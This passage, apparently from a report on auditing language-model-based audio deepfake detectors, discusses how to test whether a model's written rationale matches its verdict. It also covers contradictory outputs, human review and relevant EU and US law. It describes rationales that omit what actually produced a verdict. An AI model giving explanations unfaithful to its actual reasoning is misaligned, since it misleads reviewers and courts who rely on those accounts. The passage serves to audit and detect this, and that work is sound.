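A team's access to the model determines how much of this it can test. If it can see only the text output, it can count contradictions, check statements, compare one-step answers and alter the audio. It can edit rationales only if the service lets it supply the start of the model's response. Pasting an edited rationale into the question is a poor substitute, because the model may treat it as a user's opinion.

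With token probabilities, the team can also detect changes too small to reverse a verdict. Nguyen and colleagues calculate a detector's confidence from the probabilities of the two possible verdict words:

confidence in "fake" = P(fake) / (P(fake) + P(real))

If an edit to the written reasoning lowers the model's probability for "fake" from 0.99 to 0.70, the verdict stays "fake", but the text had some effect. Measuring that probability before the model writes anything and again after each passage would show whether it was already high at the start. Probabilities are less useful for classifying individual rationales. One probability-based method in Shen and colleagues' comparison, which measures how much information the reasoning adds about the answer, had an average F1 of 38%, slightly below random guessing on the same two models.

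With the model's weights, researchers can also change its internal states directly. Of the three kinds of access, only this one lets them test causes missing from the rationale without first guessing how to alter the recording.

### What to do with one contradictory output

Suppose the detector in the audit receives the bank message, cites robotic pitch in its reasons, but answers "real". The team could withhold the verdict, ask the model again or send the recording to a person. There seems to be no published comparison of these three options for audio classifiers, but the audit gives a rough idea of what each would achieve.

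Withholding the 80 contradictory verdicts raises accuracy from 91% on all 1,000 verdicts to 94.6% on the remaining 920. It removes 40 errors, but also 40 correct verdicts. Switching to the label that the rationale supports would not change accuracy here, because the rationale and the verdict are each right in half of the contradictions.

Asking the model again takes little effort but can mislead. VeriSpoof always picks the most probable next token, so the same question should produce the same answer. A model that samples its tokens may well produce a coherent answer on the second attempt. Suppose this happens for 62 of the 80 recordings and 34 of the new verdicts are right. Their accuracy is then 55%, compared with 95% for outputs that were coherent on the first attempt. If the software shows only the second answer, the analyst cannot tell that it belongs to the less accurate group. The system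 should therefore keep the first output and mark the case as doubtful.

Running a different detector is a better way to check a verdict than rerunning the same one. Nguyen and colleagues also tested conventional detectors that give only a label, and the best, AASIST-2, was right on 99.6% of clean ASVspoof 2019 recordings. It may be much less accurate on unfamiliar recordings, so the team should run it on the audit sample too.

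The right response to a contradiction also depends on the verdict and on how common fakes are. Half of the audit recordings were fake. If only one incoming recording in fifty is fake and the error rates stay the same, a "fake" verdict is right 32% of the time when the rationale supports it and only 2% of the time when the rationale contradicts it. A "real" verdict is still right 98% of the time when the rationale contradicts it. A bank that screens every call might reasonably ignore contradicted "fake" verdicts, but a forensic laboratory should not, because somebody already suspects the recordings it receives.

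Human review helps only if people are more accurate than the detector on these difficult cases. A reviewer who judges 70% of the 80 contradictory outputs correctly would raise overall accuracy from 91% to 92.6%.

The reviewer may also go along with the written explanation. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people hard factual questions along with answers from a fictional AI system. Explanations made people more accurate when the system was right (78% compared with 67% without an explanation) and less accurate when it was wrong (17% compared with 22%).

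Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. People accepted the wrong answer 70% of the time when they saw one of these, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. The published averages imply an acceptance rate of about 73% with no explanation, so adding a contradictory explanation may make people only slightly less likely to accept a wrong answer.

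This is weak evidence about audio. The questions were in text, and the researchers didn't create the contradictions, so something else about those three questions could explain the difference. None of the right answers had a contradictory explanation, so the study can't show whether people would reject a correct verdict because its explanation contradicts it. Correct verdicts with contradictory explanations are the more common problem in most of SARA's detectors on clean recordings.

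In a smaller study of 16 people, Kim and colleagues found that many participants took ChatGPT's explanations to be at least partly faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. Three participants who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected this view.

It therefore seems sensible to have a reviewer listen and decide before seeing the verdict or the rationale. The software can then show both and highlight the contradiction, as Kim and colleagues suggest. In their main experiment, links to sources also raised accuracy on wrong answers from 22% to 32% when there was no explanation, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. A comparable aid for audio would be a button that plays the stretch of sound the rationale refers to.

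### What the law requires

A written rationale alone would probably not satisfy either EU or US requirements. Article 86 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that significantly affect them and are based on certain high-risk systems. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision, and a rationale that omits what produced the verdict could get both wrong. The European Commission has since proposed delaying the high-risk rules, so a team should check whether this duty applies yet. In the US, Rule 702 sets reliability standards for expert testimony, including testimony that relies on AI. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) has drafted a Rule 707 that would apply the same standards to AI output presented at trial without an expert witness. A party would ordinarily still need an expert to explain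 to the judge how the system reliably produced the output. If nobody could explain the process, the judge should usually exclude the evidence unless an expert could show, for example through validation studies, that the error rate was low. Judges would also consider whether the tests resembled the case at hand and whether others could reproduce the output. An audit could help establish these points, unlike a rationale. But the committee did not advance the draft in May 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving slowly toward shelving the project.
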